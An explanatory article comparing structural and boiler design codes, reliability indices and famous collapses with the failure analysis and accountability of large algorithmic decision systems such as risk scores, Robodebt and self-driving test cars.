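# Design codes, failure analysis and accountability standards for large AI decision systems

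## What is a societal-scale decision system, and why compare it with a bridge?

A societal-scale decision system is a combination of software, people and surroundings that draws inferences about a large population and makes or shapes decisions about its members. Examples include a national prenatal screening programme, a benefits agency that uses software to work out who owes money back, and a bank that scores every loan applicant. Many of these systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which engineers fit a prediction rule to past data instead of writing it by hand.

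To keep large and dangerous constructions safe, engineers in older fields such as bridge, boiler and aircraft design follow written codes, search a design for possible failures before anyone builds it, argue in writing that it is safe enough, sign for the result and investigate when it goes wrong. Whether these practices can also govern decision systems is an open question. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did much to popularize the comparison with bridges in his essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He posted it on Medium in 2018 and published it in 2019 in the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review*, with eleven comments and his rejoinder.

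### The ultrasound

Around 2004, Jordan's pregnant wife had an ultrasound. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus, said they were markers for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show whether the fetus had the condition, but it had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that a UK statistical study had established the spots, which are calcium deposits, as a predictor about a decade earlier. He also noticed that the clinic's machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, and he told the geneticist that the spots were probably noise. She replied that this would explain a rise in Down syndrome diagnoses that had begun when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and the child was healthy. Conversable Economist's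 *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reproduces Jordan's account in full.

The figures in this example are illustrative, except for the 1 in 20 and the 1 in 300, which are Jordan's. Suppose that 1 fetus in 191 has Down syndrome, and that the old machine shows white spots in 20% of affected fetuses and 2% of the others. Spots are then ten times as likely in an affected fetus, so seeing them raises the odds from 1:190 to 10:190, a probability of 1 in 20. Suppose a sharper machine then adds harmless speckles to a random fifth of all scans. Spots now appear in 36% of affected fetuses and 21.6% of the others, so they multiply the odds by only about 1.7, and the true risk after a positive scan is about 1 in 115. If the clinic still quotes 1 in 20, the number of women given that figure rises from about 2,100 to about 21,700 per 100,000 pregnancies.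 If they all accept amniocentesis, which kills about 1 fetus in 300, the procedure kills about 72 fetuses instead of 7.

It is hard to identify a part that failed. The scanner produced a sharper image than its predecessor. Nothing in the story suggests that the UK statisticians made an error on the images they had. The geneticist quoted the accepted figure, and amniocentesis would have given the couple a dependable answer. The fault lay in how the parts were connected, because nobody was responsible for checking whether a result from one machine still held on another. The system lacked what Jordan, borrowing a term from database research, calls provenance: where the data arose, what inferences people drew from them, and how relevant those inferences are to the present case. Machine-learning researchers would call the clinic's problem a distribution shift, a difference between the data used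 to build or test a model and the cases to which it is applied.

Scanning ten times as many British women on the same old scanners would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, separates several sources of uncertainty that people tend to lump together. Sampling uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. Other sources are information asymmetry, where one party knows something and has a reason to hide it, and the "when, where, and who" of data collection.

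The story is weak evidence because it is one father's recollection. He also claims that many thousands of people worldwide received the same diagnosis that day and that a number of babies died needlessly, but this rests on what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The story is still useful as a clear example of a kind of failure for which better-documented cases exist.

### The basic terms

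A model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs, such as white spots on a scan, into an estimate, such as 1 in 20. The system is everything between the input and a consequence for somebody, which here means the scanner, the model, the geneticist, the conversation with the parents and the needle. Engineers call a system sociotechnical when they count people, organisations and rules as part of what they are designing. A benefits agency is an example, because whether a claimant pays depends on the program that calculates debts, the staff who read its output, the letters and the appeal procedure.

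A loss is an outcome that those affected regard as unacceptable, such as the death of a healthy fetus. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. Jordan's clinic entered a hazardous state the day it began quoting the old figure for the new machine, and it was still in that state after his family went home without a loss. Failure is a narrower idea, meaning that some part or step does not do its job, as when the scanner's screen goes dark. That failure need not create a hazard if the clinic rebooks the appointment.

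Reliability therefore differs from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does its specified job for a given time under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. The scanner may have been extremely reliable even though the system it belonged to was unsafe. Conversely, a lift that stops whenever a sensor malfunctions is unreliable, but stopping makes its passengers safer.

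Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that it does what people need it to do where they use it. A bank verifies its credit program by confirming that the program computes the score as written, and validates it by checking whether the score still predicts repayment among this year's applicants. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" in a narrower sense, for a test on data they held back from training. Such a test would have missed the ultrasound problem, because the held-back images would also have come from the old machine.

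Engineers follow three kinds of document that people often confuse. A law binds everyone under it, and a court can enforce it. For example, a statute may forbid an owner to let the public into an unsafe building. A standard is a technical document that experts agree on through a standards body, and it is usually voluntary on its own. One standard might specify how to crush a sample of concrete to measure its strength. A design code is a set of rules and calculation methods that a design must satisfy, usually with the law behind it. An engineer uses it to work out how thick a concrete beam has to be for a given load. The categories overlap because a legislature can make a standard compulsory.

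### Bridges before civil engineering

Jordan compares today's builders of inference and decision systems to the people who put up buildings and bridges long before civil engineering was a discipline. Some of those structures fell in ways their builders had not foreseen, and people died. Jordan thinks today's builders are at the same stage. They have materials, in ideas such as information, algorithm, uncertainty, inference and optimisation, but no set of principles for combining them. They therefore combine them ad hoc, and the resulting systems reach hospitals and markets before anyone understands how they can fail.

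So he asked for a new branch of engineering with its own principles of analysis and design. In engineering, analysis means predicting from a plan how something will behave, and design means producing a plan that meets a requirement. The essay doesn't work out these principles, and it contains no code or standard and no proposal for who should write or enforce one. For the clinic, a clause in a design code might require whoever replaces a scanner to re-estimate the risk from scans and births on the new machine before quoting it to a patient. Jordan's principles would be the grounds for writing such a clause.

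He also thought that the word "intelligence" had misdirected people's attention. He argued that the information technology behind a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have more in common with air traffic control than with a human brain. His case rested partly on his view in 2019 that success in imitating humans had been limited and that computers would not match human abstract reasoning for the foreseeable future. That view is now dated, since large language models, which are programs trained on massive quantities of human text, write fluent prose and work through problems that no system of 2019 could handle. The argument about bridges does not depend on that view, because the only intelligence in the ultrasound clinic was human, and a more capable model with the same outdated figures would have made the same mistake.

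### The responses, and the turn to economics

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, made the comment closest to the ultrasound problem. As Conversable Economist quotes him, the successes of the previous decade came from recording what humans do in a task and reusing the record to make new decisions. He called this "recycled intelligence" and warned that it may give systematically wrong answers. His example was the spellchecker, which for a careful speller is as likely to introduce a memorable error as to remove one. His point extends the problem with the 1 in 20 to recorded judgements in general. A judgement that was good where somebody made it can be bad where somebody else reuses it, and nobody can tell from the record alone whether it still holds.

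In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, Barbara Grosz (2019), a computer scientist at Harvard, agreed with Jordan's central call for an engineering discipline and his insistence that systems "should be built to work as claimed". But she objected that he had left out a lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge, both of which she thought should shape that discipline.

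Jordan's rejoinder, *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*, added markets to the bridge comparison. His example is an app that recommends routes to the airport. With few users it is harmless and perhaps useful. With many, it sends them all down the same road and creates the congestion they wanted to avoid, even though each individual recommendation was correct. He did not want the operator to fix this by assigning routes, because some drivers are in a hurry and others are not, and he thought it absurd to suppose that a company could gather enough data to know which. He proposed a market in which street segments bid on drivers and each driver decides in the moment how much speed is worth. He wrote that leaving markets out of such systems is like developing civil engineering while ignoring gravity. He added that markets, like gravity, sometimes bring things down and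 need taming, which for markets means regulation.

The congestion example is more convincing than the market proposed as a remedy. It identifies a failure that appears only at scale and that no inspection of a single recommendation could reveal. The remedy is harder to apply to other cases. A driver can pay for a faster road, but a pregnant woman deciding whether to have a test, or a claimant disputing a debt, has little to bid with, and a price does not correct the wrong answer they were given. Evidence that such markets work at scale is also limited. Jordan's main commercial example in 2025 is United Masters, a company that connects musicians, listeners and brands and has signed more than 1.5 million musicians. He discloses that he sits on its board and advised on the design.

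Incentives also matter more directly to the engineering question, because a supplier of decision software may well choose which test results to submit, whereas steel has the same properties whether or not it is inspected. Jordan describes work with Stephen Bates and others on this situation. A buyer tests products, the suppliers privately know which of them are poor, and some poor ones will pass by luck. The buyer offers a menu of contracts and wants a supplier to expect no profit from a product that does not work. Jordan and his collaborators proved that this holds if and only if the payoffs take the form of e-values. An e-value is computed from the test data and averages at most 1 when the product is worthless.

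A supplier might pay $1 million for a trial that a worthless product passes 5% of the time. If passing is worth $20 million, the expected return on a worthless product is 0.05 × 20 = $1 million, which only recovers the fee. If passing is worth $100 million, the expected return is $5 million, so submitting worthless products is profitable on average, and a test that was adequate at $20 million is open to gaming. Whoever sets the pass mark for a decision system therefore needs to know what a pass is worth to the supplier, as well as the test's statistics.

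### What the older disciplines had

By 2025 Jordan was more explicit about why the analogy might be weak. Chemical and electrical engineers, he writes, learned to control very complex phenomena by developing modular, transparent design concepts. Modularity let them design a large system piece by piece, then diagnose and repair it when it failed. It also let people other than the designers help change and regulate the system. These concepts rested on Schrödinger's equation and Maxwell's equations, which engineers could use to work out what a simplified module could safely leave out. AI involves comparably complex cognitive, social and commercial phenomena but has no such equations, and Jordan concludes that "we are winging it."

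Statistics does offer some pieces. One that Jordan developed with Anastasios Angelopoulos and others, called prediction-powered inference, bears directly on the stale 1 in 20. The researchers noticed that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, is accurate overall but can lead scientists to confidence intervals that are far too narrow for certain proteins with few laboratory measurements. Their correction combines many predictions with a small set of local cases whose true outcome somebody has checked. For an average, in its simplest form,

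estimate = (mean of all predictions) + (mean of truth minus prediction in the checked cases),

and the confidence interval takes account of how few checked cases there are. Suppose the ultrasound clinic had followed 1,000 flagged pregnancies on the new machine and found 9 babies with Down syndrome. The prediction was 5% for everyone, the truth 0.9%, so the correction is minus 4.1 percentage points and the estimate falls to 0.9%. The method comes with a proof, under standard statistical assumptions, and one of these is that the checked cases resemble the ones in question. Buy another scanner and the checking starts again. That is a real design rule with a calculation attached, but it covers one join in one kind of system.

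The missing equations may not be fatal, despite what the 2025 paper suggests, and Jordan himself had earlier given a reason for doubt. In AIhub's *What is AI* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Jordan pointed out that the first chemical factories were built before the science was finished. People had some understanding and wanted to build, and they "just learned by doing", with failures along the way. If the older disciplines began this way, a design code for AI decision systems could start from the record of past failures, well before anyone has a theory that explains them.

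## How do design codes keep bridges and buildings standing?

A structural design code lets an engineer check on paper whether a building will stand by comparing the effect of the loads with the resistance of the structure. For a beam, the load effect might be the bending that people, furniture and the floor's own weight cause, and the resistance is the most bending the beam can take. Most of the code consists of rules for calculating these two quantities and for deciding how much the resistance must exceed the load effect.

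### What a code contains

Europe's main rules are the Eurocodes, ten standards that cover subjects including concrete, steel, timber, foundations and earthquakes. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the series' first standard, divides loads into permanent ones (the structure's own weight, road surfacing), variable ones (people, wind, snow) and accidental ones (explosions, vehicle impacts). The engineer looks up a value for each load and each material strength, sometimes in a national annex, which may include the country's own snow map. These values are usually cautious, with high estimates for variable loads and low ones for strengths.

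The engineer then checks the design against limit states, the conditions beyond which a structure no longer meets its design requirements. Ultimate limit states concern the safety of people or the structure, such as when a beam breaks, a wall tips over or repeated loading cracks a weld. Serviceability limit states concern normal use, comfort and appearance, such as when a floor bounces or a ceiling sags.

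Design codes create a safety margin with partial safety factors. The engineer multiplies each load by one factor and divides each strength by another, so each factor covers part of the uncertainty. Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, gives the standard load factors as 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones. Taras (2021) gives strength factors of 1.0 to 1.1 for ordinary steel. In a made-up example, a floor's own weight causes 100 units of bending in a steel beam and its occupants cause 80. The design load effect is 1.35 × 100 + 1.50 × 80 = 255. A beam with a tabulated resistance of 290 has a design resistance of 290 / 1.1 = 264, so it passes. If the owner later adds filing cabinets that raise the 80 to 100, the design load effect rises to 285 and the same beam fails the check. It would very probably still stand, since the unfactored load effect is only 200.

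Finally, design codes call for checks, which are stricter where a collapse would do more harm. For a greenhouse, EN 1990 recommends only that designers check their own calculations. For an office block, it recommends that a colleague check them, and for a concert hall or grandstand, a different organisation. The same three levels apply to inspecting the building work.

### The reliability index

Strengths and loads both vary, so no factor makes collapse impossible. Engineers therefore ask how improbable a given margin makes it. Let the resistance R and the load S be independent and normally distributed (that is, each follows a bell curve), with means μ and standard deviations σ. The margin R − S is then also normal. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The structure fails when the margin falls below zero, so the reliability index β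 counts how many standard deviations separate the average margin from zero:

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

failure probability = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of −β. Take a beam with a mean resistance of 300 and a standard deviation of 30, under a load with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 25. The index is 150 / √(900 + 625) = 150 / 39.05, or about 3.84, and the failure probability is about 6 in 100,000.

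If the mean load rises to 190 and everything else stays the same, the index falls to 110 / 39.05, or about 2.8, and the failure probability rises to about 24 in 10,000. The 27% increase in load has made failure about forty times more likely, even though the average beam's strength is still more than 1.5 times the average load.

For ordinary buildings, the target in EN 1990 is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The first beam just meets this target, while the second would miss even the 3.3 set for farm buildings that people rarely enter. The target for grandstands is 4.3. For irreversible serviceability failures, such as a permanent sag, it is only 1.5, or about 1 chance in 15. These targets are partly value judgements. EN 1990 lists the cost of reducing the risk and "public aversion to failure" as factors to weigh, and Formichi notes that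 national authorities make the final choice.

An annex to EN 1990 shows how to derive a load factor from the reliability index β. It sets the design load 0.7β standard deviations above the mean load, and the design resistance 0.8β standard deviations below the mean resistance. For the first beam and a β of 3.8, the design load is 216.5, which exceeds the design resistance of 208.8, so this shortcut narrowly rejects a beam that the full calculation narrowly accepts. The committee fixed the weights 0.7 and 0.8 to suit many mixtures of uncertainty, and here they are conservative. Dividing 216.5 by the mean load of 150 gives a load factor of about 1.44, close to those in the Eurocodes.

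Although this is the most mathematical part of the code, the committee took most of the actual factors mainly from long building tradition, according to BSI's edition. Formichi reports that when researchers tried to optimise the factors, the one for permanent loads fell to 1.20, while those for wind and snow rose to 1.94 and 2.35. In *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues advised against such a jump because the theory was open to question, the change might be very expensive, and existing buildings had no record of poor performance that would justify it.

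The 3.8 is meant for comparing designs, not for forecasting how many buildings will fall. EN 1990 describes its failure probabilities as notional, and warns that the actual frequency of failure depends heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) discusses a view that such probabilities are chiefly book-keeping, a way to keep decisions consistent with the available models and data. The spread of results also suggests caution. When JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared structural members designed under different countries' choices, the indices ran from 2.9 to 6.8. Read literally, that is a range from about 1 failure in 500 to fewer than 1 in 100 billion, a rate too low to ever observe.

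### The Quebec Bridge

An engineer cannot tell from the formula that an input is wrong. On 29 August 1907 the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction over the St Lawrence and killed 75 workers. Only 11 of the workers on the span survived, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*. The next day, the Canadian government appointed three engineers to investigate.

Peter Szlapka, an engineer at the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company, had designed the steelwork. Theodore Cooper, one of the most celebrated bridge engineers of his day, had examined and approved it for the company that commissioned the bridge. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords, which buckled near the main pier. These were the long members along the bottom edge that the bridge's weight squeezed from both ends. Szlapka had also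 underestimated the bridge's own weight, Cooper had accepted his figure, and neither had revised it. The commissioners thought this error serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been strong.

In the worked example, the true mean load was 190, but the designer's sheet still listed 150, so the index calculated from that sheet would have been a reassuring 3.84. The specification also allowed higher stresses in the steel than past practice had established, which reduced the real margin further.

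Signs of trouble appeared more than three weeks before the bridge fell. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quebec Bridge Disaster* says that Norman McLure, Cooper's young inspector on the site, reported bent chords on 6 August. Cooper wired back, "How did that happen?" McLure reported two more on 12 August, but the chief engineer, John Deans, insisted that work continue. Others blamed the bends on knocks during construction, although McLure found no sign of impact. The bow in one member grew from 19 mm to 57 mm in two weeks, according to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse*, and Cooper finally ordered a halt on 29 August. The bridge fell that evening. The commissioners concluded that nobody could have saved the bridge after 27 August, but that better judgement might have prevented the workers' deaths.

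The commissioners attributed the failure to errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper, and expressly ruled out neglect or a wish to save money. Their own findings make this seem too narrow. The bridge company had not appointed an experienced bridge engineer as its chief, so its supervision was loose. Nobody had run the special tests needed for a bridge of this size. Engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns under load to design such a span economically, and could have made it safe only by using considerably more metal. An outside expert had checked the design, as EN 1990 now recommends for the most dangerous structures, but he accepted the designer's incorrect figure for the bridge's weight. The commissioners even thought that everyone's confidence in Cooper was deserved.

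A collapse during construction of the replacement bridge killed 13 more people in 1916. Brady, in *The Quebec Bridge Collapse*, counts the founding of the American Institute of Steel Construction among the consequences of the disaster.

### Ronan Point

A code can also omit a load altogether. Ronan Point, a new tower block in east London, had no supporting frame, so its concrete panels had to carry the building. At about 5.45 am on 16 May 1968, Ivy Hodge lit a match to make tea in her 18th-storey flat. Leaking gas exploded and blew out a side wall, and the whole corner of the block collapsed. The Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered* (2018) reports four dead and 17 injured, while Inside Housing's *The LPS files* reports five dead.

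A public inquiry reported within six months, and the government fully accepted its findings on the causes (Hansard, 1968). Most of the structural engineers who developed such blocks had not considered progressive collapse, in which the failure of one part brings down the next. Building's *What went wrong and why* summarises the remedy as enough steel across the joints to hold the panels together, and walls arranged so that the load can take another path if one fails.

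The loads the engineers did consider were out of date. According to UNC Charlotte, they designed the block to a 1952 code, for winds of 63 miles per hour, although a wind of 105 miles per hour could be expected 200 feet up about once in sixty years. Wind pressure rises with the square of speed, so the stronger wind would exert almost three times the pressure. The National Physical Laboratory had published evidence in 1963 of higher winds. The inquiry found that a strong wind or a fire could also have started a progressive collapse.

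The government then required new blocks of more than five storeys to withstand an explosive pressure of 34 kilopascals, or about three and a half tonnes per square metre, according to Designing Buildings. The Building Regulations now also have a general rule that an accident must not cause a collapse "to an extent disproportionate to the cause". Engineers call this property robustness, and EN 1990 includes it too. One way to achieve it is to design a structure that survives the loss of any single member.

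Designing for robustness can protect a building against hazards that a list of loads leaves out. The designer asks what happens if a wall is lost for any reason, without having to foresee a gas leak. But new rules do little for old buildings. Inside Housing reports that an estimated 350 large-panel blocks in England still have mains gas.

### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

The requirement about disproportionate collapse is performance-based, which means it fixes the result and leaves the means to the designer. A prescriptive rule fixes the means, such as the thickness of the steel bars across each joint. The 34-kilopascal requirement falls between the two, because it sets a load to resist without dictating how to build the wall. Some engineers found even that too specific. The Institution of Structural Engineers worried in its *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing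 and Local Government* (1969) that the ministry had taken the evidence on gas explosions too literally.

A builder can follow a prescriptive rule without knowing much theory, and an inspector can check compliance with a tape measure. But the rule becomes outdated, as the 1952 wind speeds did, and it can block a better design that its writers didn't foresee. Performance-based rules allow such a design, provided that someone demonstrates that it works and someone else is competent to judge the demonstration.

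New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that came into force in January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* says the aim was more innovation and efficiency. The British trade magazine *Building* reports that builders put up 89,000 leaking and rotting homes between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes, with a repair bill of up to £5 billion. The code was not the only cause, and Mosley also points to political pressure to cut building costs. In 2004 the government replaced the regime with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as more conservative but still performance-based.

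In defence of the 1993 code, Building Today argues that no leaky building complied with it, since the code required walls that kept water out and these walls did not. That may well be true, but if builders could break the rule on tens of thousands of houses without an inspector stopping them, the rule gave inspectors too little that they could check before people moved in.

The Eurocodes combine prescriptive and performance-based approaches. EN 1990 has Principles, to which it generally permits no alternative, and Application Rules, which are accepted ways of satisfying them. A designer may replace an Application Rule after showing that the substitute is at least as safe, but can then no longer claim that the design fully follows the standard. A prescriptive rule might require the ultrasound clinic to follow 1,000 flagged pregnancies on any new scanner before quoting a risk. A performance-based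 rule might require the quoted risk to match the rate among the clinic's own patients. The second rule is closer to what parents need, but the clinic can't tell whether it complies unless it tracks its patients' births.

### Boilers, and the evidence that codes save lives

The longest record of deaths before and after a code comes from steam boilers. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gave an insurer's count of 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries in the United States in 1880. Sawmills and other woodworking mills topped the list. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year. The handbook *Steam* gives 198 for 1887 and says the yearly average had stayed about the same for a decade, excluding unrecorded explosions.

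On 20 March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where it was in use during maintenance on a newer one. It shot up through three floors and the roof, and the building collapsed. Burning coals set fire to the wreckage, gas from broken pipes fed the flames, and 58 people died. No state had a legal code for boilers at the time, according to the *Engineering History* of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME began work on one in 1911 and published it in 1914–15. Committees of expert volunteers wrote the code, as they still do. Invention & Technology calls it the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers and pressure vessels.

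Deaths are now far rarer. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* counts 127 deaths in North America in the ten years from 1992, just under 13 a year. That is about a twentieth of the American figure for 1880, even though the newer count covers a larger area and includes other pressure vessels.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the code. Over the same century, steelmakers learned to make better steel, and electric motors replaced the boilers in many sawmills. Insurers were inspecting boilers before the code existed. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, and there is no control group of bridges built without codes. For structures, the evidence is mostly the satisfactory record that made the Eurocode committee reluctant to change its factors, and what Taras describes as about 70 years of experience with ordinary steels at roughly the same notional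 level of safety. It is reasonable to believe that codes saved many lives, but these figures don't show how many.

ACHR News also reports that human error is the leading cause of the remaining accidents. This fits the warning in EN 1990, and we would expect it if codes had dealt mainly with failures that calculation can prevent.

### What codes depend on

Design codes have worked under conditions that do not hold everywhere. Engineers can measure loads by weighing a floor or recording wind for decades, and the wind does not change in response to the code. They can also test materials. A steelmaker can pull samples apart and expect the next batch to behave in much the same way. A buyer facing the suppliers in Jordan's contract example cannot expect that consistency.

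Codes also depend on repeated designs, because a rule drawn from a thousand ordinary beams is a good guide to the next ordinary beam. The Eurocodes do not specifically cover unusual forms of construction, and designers must seek additional expert advice for them. The Quebec Bridge was unusual in this sense, because its designers had gone beyond what anyone knew about large steel columns.

Failures also have to be visible. The collapse of the corner of Ronan Point was obvious, and the minister appointed the inquiry the next day. In New Zealand, the timber rotted out of sight, so the failure was harder to notice. An outdated risk estimate of 1 in 20 is even harder to notice because it looks the same as a correct one.

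Slow change gives code writers time to learn. The European Commission started the Eurocode programme in 1975, and EN 1990 appeared in 2002. Formichi dates the second generation to 2027, and BSI will not withdraw the first generation in Britain until 30 March 2028. This pace is tolerable for concrete, but even in building, the 1952 code had fallen behind what scientists knew about wind.

The last condition is a named responsible engineer. EN 1990 assumes that qualified and experienced people choose the structural system and design the structure, that others supervise the work, and that the owner maintains the building and uses it as the designers intended. In many places the law also requires engineers to hold a licence, which they can lose, as happened after the Hyatt Regency walkways in Kansas City collapsed in 1981. The commissioners at Quebec could identify who had designed the chords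 and who had approved them, but at the ultrasound clinic nobody had signed for the use of the old statistic with the new scanner.

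## How do decision systems fail when most of their parts work?

Investigators of the Quebec Bridge and Ronan Point collapses could identify from the wreckage which chord buckled and which wall blew out. A decision system can harm far more people without leaving such physical evidence, because its software may have worked exactly as specified. The best-known cases include an American health-care score, an Australian debt programme, a Dutch benefits scandal and a self-driving test car.

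### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to pick out the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest such tools at an academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

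The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

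The developers had trained the tool to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year, and it did that accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But costs depend on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, for reasons that may include poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. To predict costs correctly for both groups, the tool therefore had to underrate how ill Black patients were, even though race was not among its inputs. This is label bias, in which the outcome a model learns to predict differs systematically from the one people care about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the hospital tool as a well-known case.

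Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile for enrolment, which gave them a chance to correct the scores, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness in each score band would have made it 26.9%.

### Robodebt

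Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used no machine learning. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes it, a program took a benefit recipient's annual income from the tax office, averaged it over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the recipient had to show that the reported income was right, or the government demanded money back.

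Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office's total of A$26,000 and the fortnightly average of A$1,000 are both correct, but the program counts that average as undeclared income in every benefit fortnight. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a made-up rate), the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500 for someone who owes nothing. An expert who reported to the scheme's Royal Commission explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

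Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food or took their own lives. It puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, after a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026. Prime Minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

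Before Robodebt, compliance officers sometimes averaged a person's income as a last resort, after looking for better information from the recipient and third parties. Robodebt kept the averaging but dropped the officers' search.

### Childcare benefits and a test car

Dutch officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, according to an early count in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022). Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and some people killed themselves. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used a risk classification system, and Dobbe writes that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. He wrote before the investigations had finished, and he does not separate the harm caused by the scores from the harm caused by how officials treated families they suspected. The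 scores could only flag families, and officials then applied rules to demand money from them. Dobbe mainly criticizes the system for having no safeguards and not accounting for the effects of wrong accusations.

The Uber case differs from the others because the software clearly failed. In 2018 a test car under automated control did not recognise a person with a bicycle, and hit and killed them. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to catch the software's mistakes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that people generally do this job badly, because someone who is not actively driving becomes complacent and loses track of the situation. They add that footage from inside the car showed gaps in the driver's ability to take over.

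In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, even the software worked as designed. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that the car's automated system "was not designed to, and could not," identify a truck crossing its path. The board also found that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

### Safe parts and unsafe systems

Safety engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how parts interact and that nobody can read it off the parts one at a time. It is tempting to reply that these systems did have a faulty part, namely the specification. For the health score this is partly right. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, one to predict costs and another to predict chronic illness. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness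 model. The illness model's top group still accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model's. Changing one component therefore removed a good deal of the bias. (It did not get close to the simulated 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.)

But testing the component against its specification would never have suggested that change. The Society of Actuaries had already compared the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. The researchers found the fault only because they compared the scores with how ill the patients were, which was not part of the specification.

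### Rival explanations of accidents

The simplest way to explain an accident is as a chain of events, each causing the next, that starts with a broken part or a mistake. An engineer who thinks this way can estimate risk by multiplying probabilities. If a wrong debt has to get past three independent checks, and each check misses 1 in 100, then 1 wrong debt in a million gets through. A design code based on this view would mostly set reliability requirements for each part.

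James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A code based on this picture would require several layers of defence, and would have to make sure that they were independent, because the multiplication is wrong if they are not. Let q be the probability that all three checkers rely on the same false assumption. The probability that a wrong debt gets through is then

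q + (1 − q) × 0.01³

If q is only 1 in 1,000, about 1 wrong debt in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many as before.

Robodebt's checks were not independent, because each took its information from people who had already accepted the scheme. Ministers approved it based on short summaries from the finance department, and trusted that the welfare departments had settled whether the law needed changing. The Ombudsman found in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later established that a senior official had intentionally misled his investigation. Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model assumes that failures are random. Their objection applies more to the image of the cheese than to Reason's own work, which stressed flaws that managers and designers create long before an accident.

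Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was more pessimistic. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Complex interactions let small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interactions. A code based on Perrow's argument would forbid some designs and loosen the coupling in others, for instance by making an agency wait before it collects a disputed debt. His description fits a car at speed much better than Robodebt, which fits it poorly because anyone could check the averaging rule by hand and the government had years to stop the scheme.

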